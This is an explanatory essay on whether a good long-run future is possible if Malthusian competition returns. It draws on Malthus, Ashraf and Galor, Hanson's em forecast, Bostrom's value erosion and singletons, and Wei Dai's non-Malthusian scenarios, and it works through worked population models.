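# Can any long-run future be good if Malthusian competition is unavoidable?

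## What is the puzzle about Malthusian futures?

In a Malthusian future, the number of those competing for resources grows until each has only enough to maintain and replace itself. The idea is named after the political economist Thomas Robert Malthus (1766–1834), who applied it to human families and food. Writers on the far future also apply it to states, firms or digital copies of minds, and to any scarce resource.

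The old economics of Malthusian competition raises an ethical puzzle. People who hope for a good distant future tend to picture comfort, leisure, and room to love and learn, all of which require resources beyond what survival takes. If population growth always uses up that surplus, and if those who devote resources to these things are outcompeted by those who don't, then the future they picture is at best a pleasant but temporary stage. It is then hard to say what someone who hopes things will turn out well in the end is hoping for.

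As an argument it runs:

1. In the long run, competition for resources is unavoidable.
2. A future shaped by such competition is bad.
3. So no long-run future is good, and "a good outcome" seems to name nothing.

The argument is valid. If competition will come, it will shape whatever survives, and futures shaped that way are bad, then no long-run future can be good. A reply therefore has to reject a premise or question what "good" is measured against. Someone might argue that a strong enough authority could hold competition back, or that a fiercely competitive world could still be a good one. Someone might also accept the premises but argue that "good" should mean "better than the other futures open to us", in which case many futures could still be good.

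The three steps are a reconstruction, and the writers closest to them claim less. The boldest defender of Premise 1 is the blogger Scott Alexander. *Moloch and multi-level selection* summarizes his essay *Meditations on Moloch* as arguing that, with a few exceptions, game theory makes Malthusian scenarios inevitable. It contrasts this with the replies of another blogger, Zvi Mowshowitz, that perfect competition does not exist in the real world and that conditions change too much for any strategy to remain the best one for long. These replies describe the world so far fairly, but they carry less weight for a distant future in which change may have slowed down.

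Discussions of premise 2 usually start with the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) describes futures in which evolution, left to run freely, removes everything people care about, but it presents them as possibilities, not predictions. Carlsmith (2025), in *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, summarizes the worry that because power wins competitions and is not the same thing as goodness, anyone who trades some goodness for some power becomes likelier to win. He leaves open how bleak the resulting world would be. Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, is more cautious. He defines an "evolutionary future" as one that competition pushes in a direction almost no one would have chosen, and the definition doesn't specify whether such a future is good or bad. He notes that fitness and desirability are different properties and that it would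 be odd if they matched perfectly. But assuming that they never overlap would be just as odd, so premise 2 needs its own argument.

### Malthus's mechanism

Malthus argued in his 1798 *Essay on the Principle of Population* that population's power to grow so far exceeds the earth's power to feed it that "premature death must in some shape or other visit the human race" (quoted in an essay in The American Interest). But he was less gloomy than his reputation suggests. In the second edition, published in 1803 and cited by Bostrom, he called the prospects for easing these evils "far from being entirely disheartening".

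Ashraf and Galor (2011) state the two assumptions behind the mechanism in *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*. The first is that higher income leads to more surviving children. The second is that each extra worker adds less to output than the one before, because the amount of land is fixed.

A small model shows how the two work together. Let total output be A√N, where N is the population and A stands for technology and the quality of the land. Income per head is then A/√N, which falls as N rises. Suppose the population grows when income per head is above 1, shrinks when it is below 1, and holds steady when it equals 1. With A = 10, the population settles at 100, since 10/√100 = 1.

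Now suppose an invention doubles A to 20, which raises income per head to 2. Suppose also that each adult's number of surviving children equals his or her income, so an income of 2 doubles the population in one generation.

| Generations after the invention | Population | Income per head |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 200 | 1.41 |
| 2 | 283 | 1.19 |
| 3 | 336 | 1.09 |
| 4 | 367 | 1.04 |
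| long run | 400 | 1.00 |

Each generation's income is the square root of the previous generation's. Most of the gain is gone within two generations, and the invention eventually leaves four times as many people, each with the same income as people had before it. If a plague instead kills half of the original hundred people, the survivors' income rises to 1.41, then falls back as their descendants fill the land again. Ashraf and Galor give the Black Death as their example.

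Steady progress does not stop the mechanism either. If A grows by 10 percent every generation, income in this model settles at 1.21. Progress keeps income a fixed margin above the floor, but only while the progress continues.

Economists call the floor "subsistence", meaning the level of consumption at which a population just replaces itself. By this definition, people at subsistence need not be hungry. In Ashraf and Galor's version of the model, long-run income equals the cost of raising a child divided by the share of income that parents devote to children. That ratio depends on customs and tastes but not on technology. If everyone in the small model (with A back at 10) wanted half as many children at any given income, the population would settle at 25, with an income of 2 each. Those 25 people would still be living at subsistence, though they would be twice as well off as the hundred.

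Their comfort would not last if even one family kept the old habits. At an income of 2, that family's numbers would double every generation. As its descendants crowded the land, income would fall below 2, the restrained families would no longer replace themselves, and the floor would drop back towards 1. So restraint by most people, or even nearly all of them, would not be enough to keep income at 2.

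### How well the model fits history

If Malthus was right, then before the Industrial Revolution a country with better land or better technology should have had more people per square kilometre but no higher income per head. Ashraf and Galor tested this for the years 1, 1000 and 1500. They measured land quality by the share of land that was arable and its suitability for farming, and technology by the number of years since people in each territory took up agriculture. They used this measure of technology because territories that started farming earlier tended to have more advanced tools, transport and writing later.

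Population density behaved as the theory predicts. To check that early farming caused higher density, the researchers used the number of plant and animal species suitable for domestication that were native to each region in prehistory. Those species affected when farming began and should have had little other effect on a country's population density thousands of years later. The estimated effect of early farming was larger with this method than without it.

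In the 31 countries with income estimates for 1500, 1 percent more land productivity went with 0.58 percent more people per square kilometre but only 0.04 percent more income per head. For a farming history 1 percent longer, the figures were 1.34 percent and 0.16 percent. Neither income effect was statistically significant. The margin of error for land productivity rules out an income effect much above 0.1 percent, while the wider margin for farming history allows one of 0.4 percent.

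The income figures come from the economic historian Angus Maddison, and the test would be circular if he had filled gaps by assuming Malthusian stagnation. Maddison denied doing so, and Ashraf and Galor found the same pattern in further tests designed to address that concern. Still, reconstructed incomes for 31 countries are limited evidence for a claim about fifteen centuries.

Historians object on other grounds. Devereaux (2025), in *Fireside Friday, September 19, 2025 (On the Use and Abuse of Malthus)*, criticizes readers who insist that Roman institutions cannot have made ordinary people better off because population growth would soon have erased any gain. He grants that Malthus's conclusion follows from its premises, but argues that those premises fit almost no actual period. Pre-modern populations grew slowly, so a gain could last for centuries, and a plague, an invasion or another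 new technique usually came before the population reached its limit. As far as anyone can tell, world population has risen more or less continuously since farming began, which suggests that it was not held at a limit.

He adds that people who eat the same amount can live in very different comfort. Two peasants may each eat 3,000 calories a day, one in a mud hut with a thatched roof and no pottery, the other under a terracotta roof with good dishes and clean water from an aqueduct. A simple Malthusian analysis treats them as equally well off. Estimates of income per head for the year 1500 may well miss much of the difference.

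Both sides can be largely right, because Ashraf and Galor compare countries after centuries of adjustment, while Devereaux cares about what happened to people within those centuries. His objection that the Malthusian long run is too long to matter is serious for a historian of Rome, but much weaker against the puzzle, which is only about the long run. His point about the aqueduct does apply to the puzzle, because it means that two populations at subsistence can lead quite different lives.

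The pattern broke after about 1800. Income per head has since risen tenfold worldwide, according to Ashraf and Galor. The essay in The American Interest credits four developments: new farmland in the Americas, Australia and New Zealand; technology, from steamships to the green revolution in agriculture; the spread of markets; and modern states able to protect and widen those markets. In the model, all four add land or raise A. That cannot be the whole explanation, because a higher A in the model leads to more people and no lasting rise in income. At an income of 10, every adult in the model would leave ten surviving children, and nothing close to that happened.

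The link between income and births changed in what demographers call the demographic transition. Death rates fall first and population surges, then birth rates fall too as societies grow richer and better educated. Malthus was writing in Britain near the start of the surge and, according to Devereaux, mistook a phase that each society goes through once for a permanent law. Devereaux expects world population to peak later this century at about 10.5 billion, a number that farmers can already feed. *From Stagnation to Growth* (Galor 2004) surveys "unified growth theory", economists' attempt to explain the long stagnation and the escape from it in one model.

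Bostrom's blunter explanation is that most people do not want as many children as they could support, and that humans take a long time to grow up. He thinks biology, culture or technology could remove both of these present-day conditions. The economist Robin Hanson, whom Assadi cites, likewise treats the modern era as a brief interlude between two Malthusian ages.

### Four claims under one word

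"Malthusian" has come to cover at least four claims, and much of the puzzle's force comes from sliding between them.

Low income per head is the only one of these that the model implies. Its hundred inhabitants are all alike, they do not fight or displace one another, and nothing prevents them from singing. Bostrom notes that humans were already dancing, joking and doing many other things that are useless in a narrow sense in the Pleistocene, long before anyone was rich. Whether lives at that level of income are worth living is a separate dispute.

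Selection is a separate process, in which types that copy themselves or gather resources faster come to make up more of the population. The family with the old habits, spreading among its restrained neighbours, was an example. Selection requires that members of the population differ, but not that they be poor. Bostrom cites the Hutterites, an Anabaptist sect that rejects birth control, whose women have nine children on average. A type that starts as one person in a thousand and doubles every generation outnumbers a stationary majority after ten generations, and everyone could be getting richer throughout. A group that loses this contest may go extinct, or it may survive, perhaps in undiminished numbers, while its share of the world's wealth shrinks towards nothing. Bostrom counts both outcomes as disasters, the second because of all that others then do with the resources.

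Some writers have in mind a wasteful race. Two powers that each build a vast arsenal out of fear of the other would both prefer smaller arsenals and more of everything else. In Carlsmith's example, rival parties race to colonize the universe, each burning most of the resources it reaches to get to the next place a little sooner. Neither case requires a growing population or low incomes. All the parties would gain if they all stopped, so an agreement they could trust would solve the problem, though such agreements are hard to make.

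The last concern is the loss of valued traits, which some authors call value erosion. Bostrom imagines "uploads", or working digital copies of human brains, that stay competitive by buying one mental function after another from specialist suppliers, first arithmetic, then language, then decisions about their own lives. Eventually the economy may consist of very capable components, none of them conscious. Such a world could be immensely rich, but Bostrom calls it, in a sense, uninhabited, because nobody would be there to enjoy the wealth.

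The argument needs "competition" to mean the same thing in both premises. The best case for premise 1 concerns low income and selection, and it rests largely on simple arithmetic, since unchecked population growth eventually overtakes any fixed or slowly growing stock of resources. The best case for premise 2 concerns Bostrom's uninhabited economy. Connecting the two requires showing that scarcity or selection would in fact eliminate consciousness, affection and play. That depends on which kinds of mind turn out to be efficient, and Bostrom claims only that we have no good reason to rule this outcome out, which is weaker than claiming that we have reason to expect it.

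### The value-based reply

On a value-based account, a future is good to the extent that agents with good values direct its resources. Who does the work and how hard the competition was do not matter in themselves.

Carlsmith draws the distinction behind this view using the example of a parent who hires a guard to watch over the children at night. The guard does the work, the parent's values direct it, and those values concern the children. In human life these three roles usually go together, since most people work for the sake of themselves and their families, but they can be separated. A competitive economy may demand tireless workers of an unfamiliar kind and still serve ends that people today would recognize as good.

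On this account, anyone with good values will still care whether the work is miserable for the workers, and will give up some output to prevent that.

Christiano (2013), in *Why might the future be good*, gives the fullest early defence. He denies that natural selection as such favours selfishness. Take someone who wants to fill the universe with happy people and someone who wants to fill it with copies of himself. Both have reason to survive, gather resources and defend them, and neither will let the other expand unopposed. They may behave alike for a very long time and differ only in how they finally use the resources they have gathered. Christiano also thinks that the goodness of a world comes mostly from deliberate efforts to make it good, and much less from people looking after their own interests. He says this judgement reflects his own values, on which a world with twice as many happy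 people is twice as good. Carlsmith starts from a similar assumption, that good futures need at least some power in the hands of those who care about the good, which he admits is not obvious. A reader who thinks that good lives mostly arise as a by-product of people pursuing their own ends will find the account less persuasive.

Its target is premise 2. On this view, whether a future is good depends only on the purposes its work serves, and competition can shape how the work is done without determining those purposes. Low income per worker is then not an objection in itself, and a wasteful race leaves fewer resources for those purposes without making them worse. Selection is more dangerous because it may affect which values survive. Carlsmith's hardest case is a rival with "locust" values, which aim only at growing and consuming resources as fast as possible. Such a rival might gain an advantage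 by using up resources that anyone else would want to save, and no treaty would appeal to it, since it likes the race. If that advantage is real, a narrower version of premise 2 still holds, namely that competition makes a future bad when it takes resources away from those who would have used them well.

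## Why might Malthusian conditions return?

Those who expect Malthusian conditions to return think neither rising incomes nor small families can last. The matter and energy within reach are finite, so growth must eventually slow to almost nothing. People who want large families will leave more descendants than people who don't. And if minds can one day run on computers, their numbers could double within days. Robin Hanson has done the most to combine these claims into a single forecast.

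### Growth against distance

A quantity that grows by 1 percent a year doubles about every 70 years. Over 10,000 years, roughly the time since farming began, it multiplies by about 10^43.

Suppose settlers leave Earth in every direction at the speed of light, which no ship could quite reach. After 10,000 years they hold a sphere 10,000 light-years in radius. If stars were as closely packed throughout the sphere as they are near the Sun, it would contain about 17 billion of them (the true number is smaller, because the Galaxy is a flat disc). If today's population of eight billion grew by 1 percent a year throughout, there would be nearly 10^43 people for every star. Our solar system contains about 10^57 atoms. If other systems are similar, each person would have some 10^14 atoms, about as many as there are in one human cell.

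Even with faster ships, a population growing at any steady rate, however low, must eventually grow faster than the space open to it. The volume of an expanding sphere grows with the cube of time, so its yearly growth rate is 3 divided by the number of years since departure. That is 3 percent after a century, 1 percent after three centuries and 0.03 percent after 10,000 years. Bostrom makes the same point in terms of the sphere's surface. Even at light speed, the rate at which new resources arrive grows only with the square of time.

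Better technology would delay Malthusian conditions for less time than one might expect. The computer scientist Nick Szabo, in *Staving Off Cosmic Malthus* (2009), suggests that an advanced civilization could store information in photons instead of atoms. His figures imply room for roughly 10^40 bits per atom of the Sun, though he calls the physics very speculative. But at 1 percent annual growth, a population fills each tenfold increase in room in 231 years, so 10^40 times as much room would last only about 9,300 more years. Szabo concludes that as long as Darwinian competition in reproduction continues, his scheme would only delay Malthusian conditions.

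Resources would have to grow exponentially to keep up with exponential population growth. The computer engineer Wei Dai collected possible escapes from Hanson's forecast in *Non-Malthusian Scenarios*, and a reader there proposed making new universes and sending the surplus population into them. Hanson answered that being able to create a universe doesn't mean being able to move 10^70 creatures into it. Another reader replied that if making and entering a universe took few resources compared with what it contained, people could keep doing it forever and outpace any slower population growth. That argument is correct, but it relies on physics that nobody has worked out.

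The arithmetic shows that resources must eventually grow more slowly than a population could, but not that population will in fact grow. A population of constant size can live on a fixed stock for as long as the stock lasts. Hanson accordingly concludes only that economic growth must fall below "feasible population growth rates" within a million years.

### Does value need matter?

The sphere limits the supply of atoms, but people might keep getting richer by making better use of the atoms they have. Hanson (2009) argues in *Limits To Growth* that this kind of growth has a limit too. He starts with ten billion people and a world economy that doubles every fifteen years. After 10,000 years the economy would be 10^200 times as large. The Galaxy, which holds most of the matter within a million light-years, has about 10^70 atoms. Each atom would therefore have to support 10^140 people at today's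 standard of living, or one person 10^140 times as rich, or some mixture of the two. Hanson thinks both are physically impossible for creatures like us.

The economist Bryan Caplan, writing at Econlib (2009), objected that "Economics is about value, not matter." He expected working virtual reality within a century and saw no reason why growth could not then continue for ever inside simulations. He argued that everyone could have a private utopia, and few would care whether it was accurate at the microscopic level. In a second post, *Robin's Atoms* (2009), he imagined a universe with one inhabitant and one excellent virtual reality machine, in which whatever the inhabitant thinks happens. Caplan asked why, if the inhabitant accepts the simulation as a good substitute for reality, we should not call his standard of living infinitely higher than ours.

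Hanson replied by asking what such a person would give up for it. In his example, someone at subsistence can either take today's average world income for certain, about twenty times higher, or roll 69 ten-sided dice and receive an income 10^140 times subsistence only if every die shows a 1. If satisfaction rises with the square root of income, this person should choose the dice. Hanson does not find it credible that any experience could be worth such a gamble.

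The result depends heavily on the square-root assumption. Economists often assume instead that each doubling of income adds the same amount of satisfaction. An income twenty times higher is a little over four doublings, and one 10^140 times higher is about 465. On that assumption the dice are a bad bet, and the person should give up the certain raise only for odds better than about 1 in 108. The prize would add about 108 times as much satisfaction as the raise, which is very good but not incredible. The thought experiment therefore shows less than Hanson thinks, though anyone who makes this objection must accept that endless exponential growth in income would bring only slow, steady gains in satisfaction.

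Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, supposes in *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"* that the best second of someone's life is worth as much as everything the world produces in a year. He then imagines one person for every atom in the Galaxy, each living a year made up entirely of such seconds. Growth of 2 percent a year would reach this total in a little over 9,000 years. (He counts ten times too many seconds in a year, but correcting this moves the date by only about a century.) Another 1,200 years of growth would require something 20 billion times better still. Karnofsky grants that this is not a proof, but he asks why anyone should expect a trend that is a couple of centuries old to continue for another hundred centuries.

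A reply to him, *This Can Go On, Pt. 2*, argues that intuition is a poor guide to how far value can grow. Income per head in the United States is over 150 times what it was in ancient societies. An ancient Egyptian farmer told of this might have imagined having five times as many crops, tools and manuscripts, but that would still leave a factor of thirty unexplained. The essay also argues that it would be odd for physics to contain a constant for the greatest possible value of an atom. Both points are reasons to be less confident in Hanson's and Karnofsky's conclusions, but neither is a positive reason to expect value to grow without limit.

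Hanson once wrote that he knew of no law limiting economic value per atom. When Wei Dai reminded him of this, he replied that he could not prove such a limit but could still estimate one from the best physics available. His answer seems a fair description of where the question stands.

The puzzle about Malthusian futures does not depend on settling whether value per atom is unlimited. Premise 1 concerns how many claimants a stock of resources can sustain, and every claimant needs some matter and energy, however good his inner life. Caplan's emperor, for example, needs a machine to run on. If two emperors can share the machine, and then four, their number can grow until each has the smallest share that will run an emperor. They would then be at subsistence in the sense used here, since nobody could add another emperor without removing one. If Caplan is right about value, their lives might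 still be magnificent. Unlimited value per atom is therefore a better argument against premise 2 than against premise 1.

### Selection for large families

Even with these physical limits, people could stop multiplying, as many populations now have. Evolution is the reason to doubt that this will last.

Bostrom observes that a person who wanted as many offspring as possible would donate to sperm or egg banks at every opportunity. Few people do, because few have a strong desire for reproductive success itself. Their ancestors didn't need one, since a desire for sex and an attachment to infants produced enough descendants until contraception let people have sex without having children. Bostrom calls this an "evolutionary disequilibrium" because human dispositions evolved under different conditions and do not maximize offspring under current ones. He thinks that if technology and society stayed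 as they are now, people would probably evolve a direct desire for descendants or a strong instinctive aversion to birth control.

Customs that favour large families might spread faster than genes that do. Bostrom cites the Hutterites, as well as findings that Roman Catholic women have about 20 percent more children than women of other religions, and that university-educated women have 35 percent fewer than women with less than seven years of schooling. He also cites evidence that genes account for part of the variation in family size.

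The physicist Charles Galton Darwin made this argument before Bostrom, in *The Next Million Years* (1952). He expected that, with contraception available, people who want children for their own sake would have more of them than others, so a society would restrain its population growth only until their descendants predominated.

A simple calculation shows how selection would raise fertility. Suppose half the women in a population have one child and half have three, for an average of two. Three-quarters of the next generation then come from the larger families. If daughters copied their mothers exactly, the average would jump to 2.5. If they inherited only a fifth of their mothers' difference from the average, it would rise to 2.1. With the same variation and resemblance in every generation, it would reach 2.8 after ten generations, or about three centuries.

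The economists Jason Collins and Lionel Page applied this reasoning to population forecasts in *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely in the foreseeable future* (2019). The United Nations had assumed that fertility in countries past the demographic transition would settle around a long-term average. Collins and Page instead modeled children as partly inheriting their parents' tendency to have more or fewer offspring. In their model, children from large families make up more of each generation, so fertility in those countries rises again and world population grows larger than the United Nations forecast.

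So far, birth rates have fallen. Women worldwide now probably have too few children to keep population constant in the long run, and in South Korea the average has been below one since 2018. Devereaux expects that when world population peaks, more energy will be available per person than today.

World fertility has fallen from about five children per woman in the early 1960s to a little over two, a drop of nearly three in about two generations. Selection in the example above adds about a tenth of a child per generation. Changes in schooling, work, contraception and custom have had more than ten times as large an effect, and a model of heritable fertility can't predict how these factors will change next. Collins and Page's forecast is best read as describing what happens if they stop changing, and Bostrom attaches the same condition to his claim.

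Low birth rates do not refute the selection argument, and in one respect they strengthen it. A minority that starts at one in a thousand and doubles every generation needs ten generations to outnumber a stationary majority, but only five if the majority halves every generation, as it does when women average about one child.

The outcome then depends on whether the minority's children stay in the group and have large families themselves. A group whose women have nine children each will grow as long as more than two of the nine survive and do so. But the Hutterite figure of nine comes from a study published in 1953, and Hutterite families have become much smaller since. Family size could fall in other high-fertility groups too. One reader of *Non-Malthusian Scenarios* points out that having fewer children benefits the parents immediately, and wonders how many people leave such groups for that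 reason.

In a more general form of this objection, Szabo suggests that culture might keep evolving faster than genes and so overcome each new genetic adaptation. In Wei Dai's account of how this could happen, ideas that lead people to spend their time spreading ideas instead of raising children will reach more minds. Genes that make people resist such ideas will then gain an advantage, but the ideas might stay ahead. Hanson replied by asking why having children can't be a good way to spread ideas, and the history of religion shows that it often is.

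Low-fertility cultures can spread by recruitment and high-fertility groups by having more children, and neither is certain to win. But a culture that depends on recruitment has to keep recruiting forever, and this gets harder because the groups that lose the fewest children to it are the ones that grow. A high-fertility group only has to succeed once, somewhere, and then sustain that success. The low-fertility culture may do very well for a few centuries, but its position looks much less secure over a million years.

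### Why Hanson calls the present a dream time

Hanson gives a reason to think that culture will eventually lose its lead. In *This is the Dream Time*, he argues that our distant ancestors and distant descendants will have more in common with each other than either has with us. In his account, both live near subsistence, in scattered societies that change slowly and have little contact, and both behave in ways that fit their circumstances. Our era is a short period between them, with rapid growth and a single world culture, in which people act on beliefs and values that do not help them leave descendants. The title refers to the "dreamtime" of Aboriginal Australian tradition, whose events set the laws and symbols of everything after.

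Hanson offers several explanations for why the present is so strange. Wealth protects people from their mistakes, so they can hold beliefs that would once have ruined them. Humans evolved to use good times to win allies and build a reputation, and the whole modern era is a good time by ancestral standards, so people spend heavily on charity, medicine, politics and display. Professional entertainers and advertisers are also far better at capturing attention than campfire storytellers were. Hanson expects the demographic transition to baffle later generations most.

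Hanson thinks Malthusian conditions will return in the long run. Almost everything worth discovering will have been discovered, life will change more slowly, and behaviour will have time to adapt. He cites the Hutterites, the Hmong and the Mormons as evidence that some groups already resist the general fall in births. Unless "strong central controls" stop them, he expects such groups to eventually grow faster than the economy. He also expects those living under these conditions to be basically happy, and does not consider the outcome a disaster.

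The forecast links physical limits to selection. If growth must slow, and slower growth makes the world more stable, then the frozen society Bostrom imagined may come about on its own. The weak point is the assumption that cultural change slows when discovery does. Languages, religions and musical styles changed considerably in centuries when technology hardly did. A society that had learned everything could still change its ideas about family size every few generations.

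Hanson also calls both "wildly false beliefs" and "non-adaptive values" delusions. But a couple who simply prefer to have two children are not mistaken about anything. Selection may remove their preference, but that would not show it was an error. A reader can reject the word "delusion" and still accept the forecast.

Shortly before the essay's fifteenth anniversary, Hanson described other faults in it. He wrote in *Dreamtime Drift* that the subject of delusions had distracted him, that he had missed how quickly culture changes within the modern period, and that he had thought too little about how painful a return to strong selection might be. In *Staying Like Foragers*, he says it is likely that our civilization will fall and that groups such as the descendants of today's Amish and Haredim (strictly Orthodox Jews) will build the civilizations that replace it.

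### Minds without a childhood

Even the fastest-growing human group grows slowly, because a couple can have only about one child a year and each child takes about 15 years to reach sexual maturity. Bostrom points out that uploads would have neither limit. Copying one could take moments, and the copy would start as an adult with all the original's skills. He thinks their numbers could double in days or less. If the number doubled daily, one upload would become more than eight billion after 33 days, provided there were enough computers to run them.

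Copying also removes the uncertainty about inheritance. In the example of the two family sizes, daughters inherited a fifth of their mothers' difference from the average. A copy inherits all of the original's traits, including any willingness to be copied again. Selection could therefore start with a single willing mind, and would no longer need centuries or a religious community able to keep its young members.

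Hanson, who calls such minds "ems", short for emulations, explained on The Jim Rutt Show how this affects wages. Factories can make ems as fast as they can build the hardware, so the supply of workers grows until pay falls to near subsistence. Suppose an em earns twenty dollars an hour and costs one dollar an hour to run. Its owner, or the em itself, makes nineteen dollars an hour by adding another copy. Everyone else in the same position can do this too, so the copying continues until the wage falls to about a dollar an hour. Bostrom adds that a welfare programme that guaranteed uploads an income while letting them copy themselves freely would soon go bankrupt, however fast the economy grew.

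Humans who live by their labour would have to work for the same dollar. In *AI is Acceleration*, Hanson extends the argument to artificial intelligence in general. He writes that people grew rich over the past thousand years because they greatly increased the rate at which they can add wealth but hardly increased the rate at which they can add people. Machines that can do nearly all human work, and whose numbers can grow very fast, would end this. Wages would fall to what the machines need, far below what a human needs. Hanson advises people to insure themselves against losing their jobs.

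Economists who model full automation are less certain. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, find that if machines could do all the work of production, including making more machines, total income would grow much faster but labour's share of it would fall, so wages could rise or fall depending on other conditions. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, considers falling wages a serious possibility but notes that average wages have risen through two centuries of automation. Hanson's result is most likely to hold if machines can replace people completely and some necessary input, such as land or energy, cannot grow as fast as the number of machines. The limits on expansion through space suggest that some input will eventually fall behind.

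Copying also makes it harder to say what income "per head" means. Commenters on *Non-Malthusian Scenarios* note that each cell in a human body lives on about as little as a bacterium, but nobody calls the person poor. If a future mind grows by adding parts instead of producing offspring, its parts might all run at subsistence while the whole has plenty to spare. One reader asked what would stop these large minds from multiplying until they reached subsistence themselves. In principle nothing would, although another commenter argued that selection between such large minds would be weaker.

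### Median income and average income

In his exchange with Wei Dai, Hanson explained that the claims in his forecast were "mostly about median income, not average". The median is the income that half of people are above and half are below. He said that theory gives clearer predictions about the median.

The model in the previous section assumed that everyone shared the output equally. Suppose instead that one person owns all the land and pays each worker only what the last worker adds to output. With A at 10, the number of workers settles at 25, each with an income of 1, and the landowner receives the other 25 units. The median income of these 26 people is 1, and the average is about 1.9. Population growth has driven the workers to subsistence, but the landowner stays rich as long as he can protect his property and does not divide it among many heirs.

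Wei Dai asked whether it was a bias to predict median income because it is easier to predict, when average income might matter more. He imagined one person with half the world's income and everyone else at subsistence, which is almost exactly the landowner's position. That person could preserve a good deal of nature alone, whereas Hanson had argued that nature was doomed. The gap between average and median income can be much wider. If one person in a thousand received 99 percent of all income and the rest lived at subsistence, the average would be about a hundred times subsistence, while the median would still be at subsistence.

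So even if Hanson is right about the typical inhabitant, a Malthusian future could contain an enormous surplus. On the value-based account, how good that future would be depends heavily on what the owners did with the surplus. We can't infer from the median whether owners who spend on anything besides their own growth could keep their share.

### Arithmetic, evidence and conjecture

Only the comparison between exponential and cubic growth is arithmetic, and even that assumes that nothing can travel faster than light and that there are no other universes. How closely children's family sizes resemble their parents', how many children leave high-fertility groups, and how automation affects wages are empirical questions. Current evidence on births gives no sign of a return to Malthusian conditions this century. It is conjecture that culture will slow down when discovery does, that there is a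 ceiling on value per atom, and that anyone will ever copy a mind.

The forecast could hold even if some of the conjectures behind it are false. Heritable fertility hardly matters if minds can be copied, and if they can't, selection among ordinary families has millions of years to raise fertility. Hanson presents the forecast only as his best estimate. But both routes require that those who want to multiply remain free to do so, which neither arithmetic nor biology guarantees.

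## Could competition be held back, and at what cost?

Hanson's forecast makes an exception for "strong central controls", so even he does not hold that Malthusian conditions are strictly unavoidable. Wei Dai looks for more exceptions in *Non-Malthusian Scenarios*. He suggests that before calling an outcome inevitable, one should list every way it could fail to happen and ask whether each is really improbable. He lists six possibilities: unlimited growth, recurring disasters, "selfish memes", non-human capital, strong defence and a single world power.

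### Escapes that need no ruler

Unlimited growth depends on the physics of new universes and on whether value per atom has a ceiling. Szabo's photon storage would enlarge the stock of resources without making it infinite. Szabo also considered storing minds in quantum states. Memory would then be plentiful, but every act of recalling or thinking would use up exponentially more of it. Such minds would still face scarcity, and could last only by hibernating for longer and longer periods and waking for fewer and fewer events.

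Wei Dai's category of disasters includes disease, war, aliens and, if our world is a simulation, whoever runs it. Any of these could keep incomes up, but only by killing people very often. In the small model used earlier, where income per head falls as population grows, a plague that killed half the population every generation would keep incomes between 1.4 and 2 times the floor. If the same plague came once every five generations, incomes would fall to within about 1 percent of the floor before it returned. A commenter pointed out that relying on disasters also keeps the worst part of Malthus's picture, in which much of the population dies before having children.

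Selfish memes, discussed in the previous section, are ideas that spread at the expense of raising children. Hanson objected that if such ideas could crowd out parenthood, they should crowd out every other use of resources as well. The reply was that a new idea might still appear at any moment and reduce population growth for a while. One commenter wondered whether rich altruists could keep inventing entertainments more absorbing than parenthood. Another answered that the Anabaptists have already resisted shopping malls, pop music and the internet, and that such a plan would fail completely unless it worked on everyone, because those who resisted would keep multiplying.

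The argument from non-human capital is that a nation's power depends on machines as well as people, and past some point, spending money on machinery adds more power than spending it on raising another person. Nations that let their populations grow beyond that point would weaken, and would either correct the mistake or fall to stronger neighbours. Wei Dai believed this was why China adopted its one-child policy. Hanson told him to learn more about the economics of growth. Wei Dai replied with a fuller version, in which military power requires a lot of machinery per person, and in peacetime the same machinery produces plenty of consumer goods.

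The trouble is that in peacetime, a nation that uses its spare machinery to make consumer goods gives up weapons, or more machinery, that a rival could be building. If competition among nations is strict enough to put a nation with too many people at a disadvantage, it should do the same to a nation with too many consumer goods.

### Defended borders

Strong defence, such as the threat of nuclear retaliation, would let a nation limit its own population and keep everyone else out. Hanson granted that this could keep the median income high inside such nations, but said it would not ensure a high median worldwide.

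The small model, in which ten nations have equal land, shows why. A nation that lets its population grow settles at 100 people with a subsistence income of 1, while one that holds income at 2 has only 25 people. If five nations limit their populations this way, they contain 125 people and the other five contain 500, so the median person lives at subsistence. Nine nations would have to limit their populations before the median person had an income of 2. The higher the income these nations maintain, the fewer people they contain and the less they count towards the median.

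Wei Dai accepted that strong defence might not be enough, and that something else would have to lead a large majority of nations to limit their populations. He added that without strong defence every nation would have to agree, which is much less likely. Hanson's objection is somewhat weaker on a value-based account, because the five restrained nations have only a fifth of the world's people but half its land, and how good the world is depends largely on what they do with that land.

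Another commenter in *Non-Malthusian Scenarios* doubted that nations would wait for median income to fall. Hanson put today's median at five to ten times subsistence. The commenter thought the prospect of such a large drop might provoke wars of extermination, so nations that limited their own populations might use nuclear threats to make their neighbours do the same. That policy goes well beyond defence and comes close to world government.

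Each nation would also have to restrain its own people. Readers proposed mild measures, such as a contraceptive implant at puberty that anyone could switch off, or taxes on large families. Others replied that people who switched off the implant or paid the tax would leave more descendants, so the measures would work only for a time. A more hopeful reader compared society to the human body. Most of the body's cells can divide, but chemical signals limit how much healthy ones divide, and the immune system kills most of those that become cancerous. A global society might likewise add new controls faster than people evolved ways around the old ones.

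### Changing what competition rewards

Bostrom defines a "singleton" as a world order with only one independent decision-making power at the highest level. It could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a stable alliance of leading powers, a superintelligent machine or a moral code that everyone shares and enforces. Wei Dai's singleton limits population, while Bostrom gives it the larger task of deciding which kinds of agent prosper.

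Bostrom asks what we could do if evolution, left alone, would eliminate "eudaemonic agents", meaning those who remain conscious and still do things for their own sake. We might try to stop their more efficient rivals from arising. Error-correcting codes could make copying almost perfect, but new kinds of agent also come from learning, growing up and combining parts of different minds. Only a society that banned experiment and enhancement could rule those out. It is also too late to keep such rivals from arising, since some people alive today would happily copy themselves and give up leisure if they could, and Bostrom sees no practical and ethical way to remove them.

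The alternative is to arrange society so that eudaemonic agents do well in it. Laws and institutions already influence who prospers in every society. In Bostrom's example of uploads who outsource one mental function after another, a ban would be simple but would sacrifice productivity, so he prefers to tax the practice and subsidize whole minds. Suppose that, for the same running cost, a stripped-down mind produces 12 units where a whole mind produces 10, and that on a few special jobs it produces 30. A ban would give up both gains. A tax of one-sixth of the stripped-down mind's output would cut the 12 to 10, removing its advantage on ordinary jobs, but would still leave it 25 units on the special jobs, compared with 10 for a whole mind.

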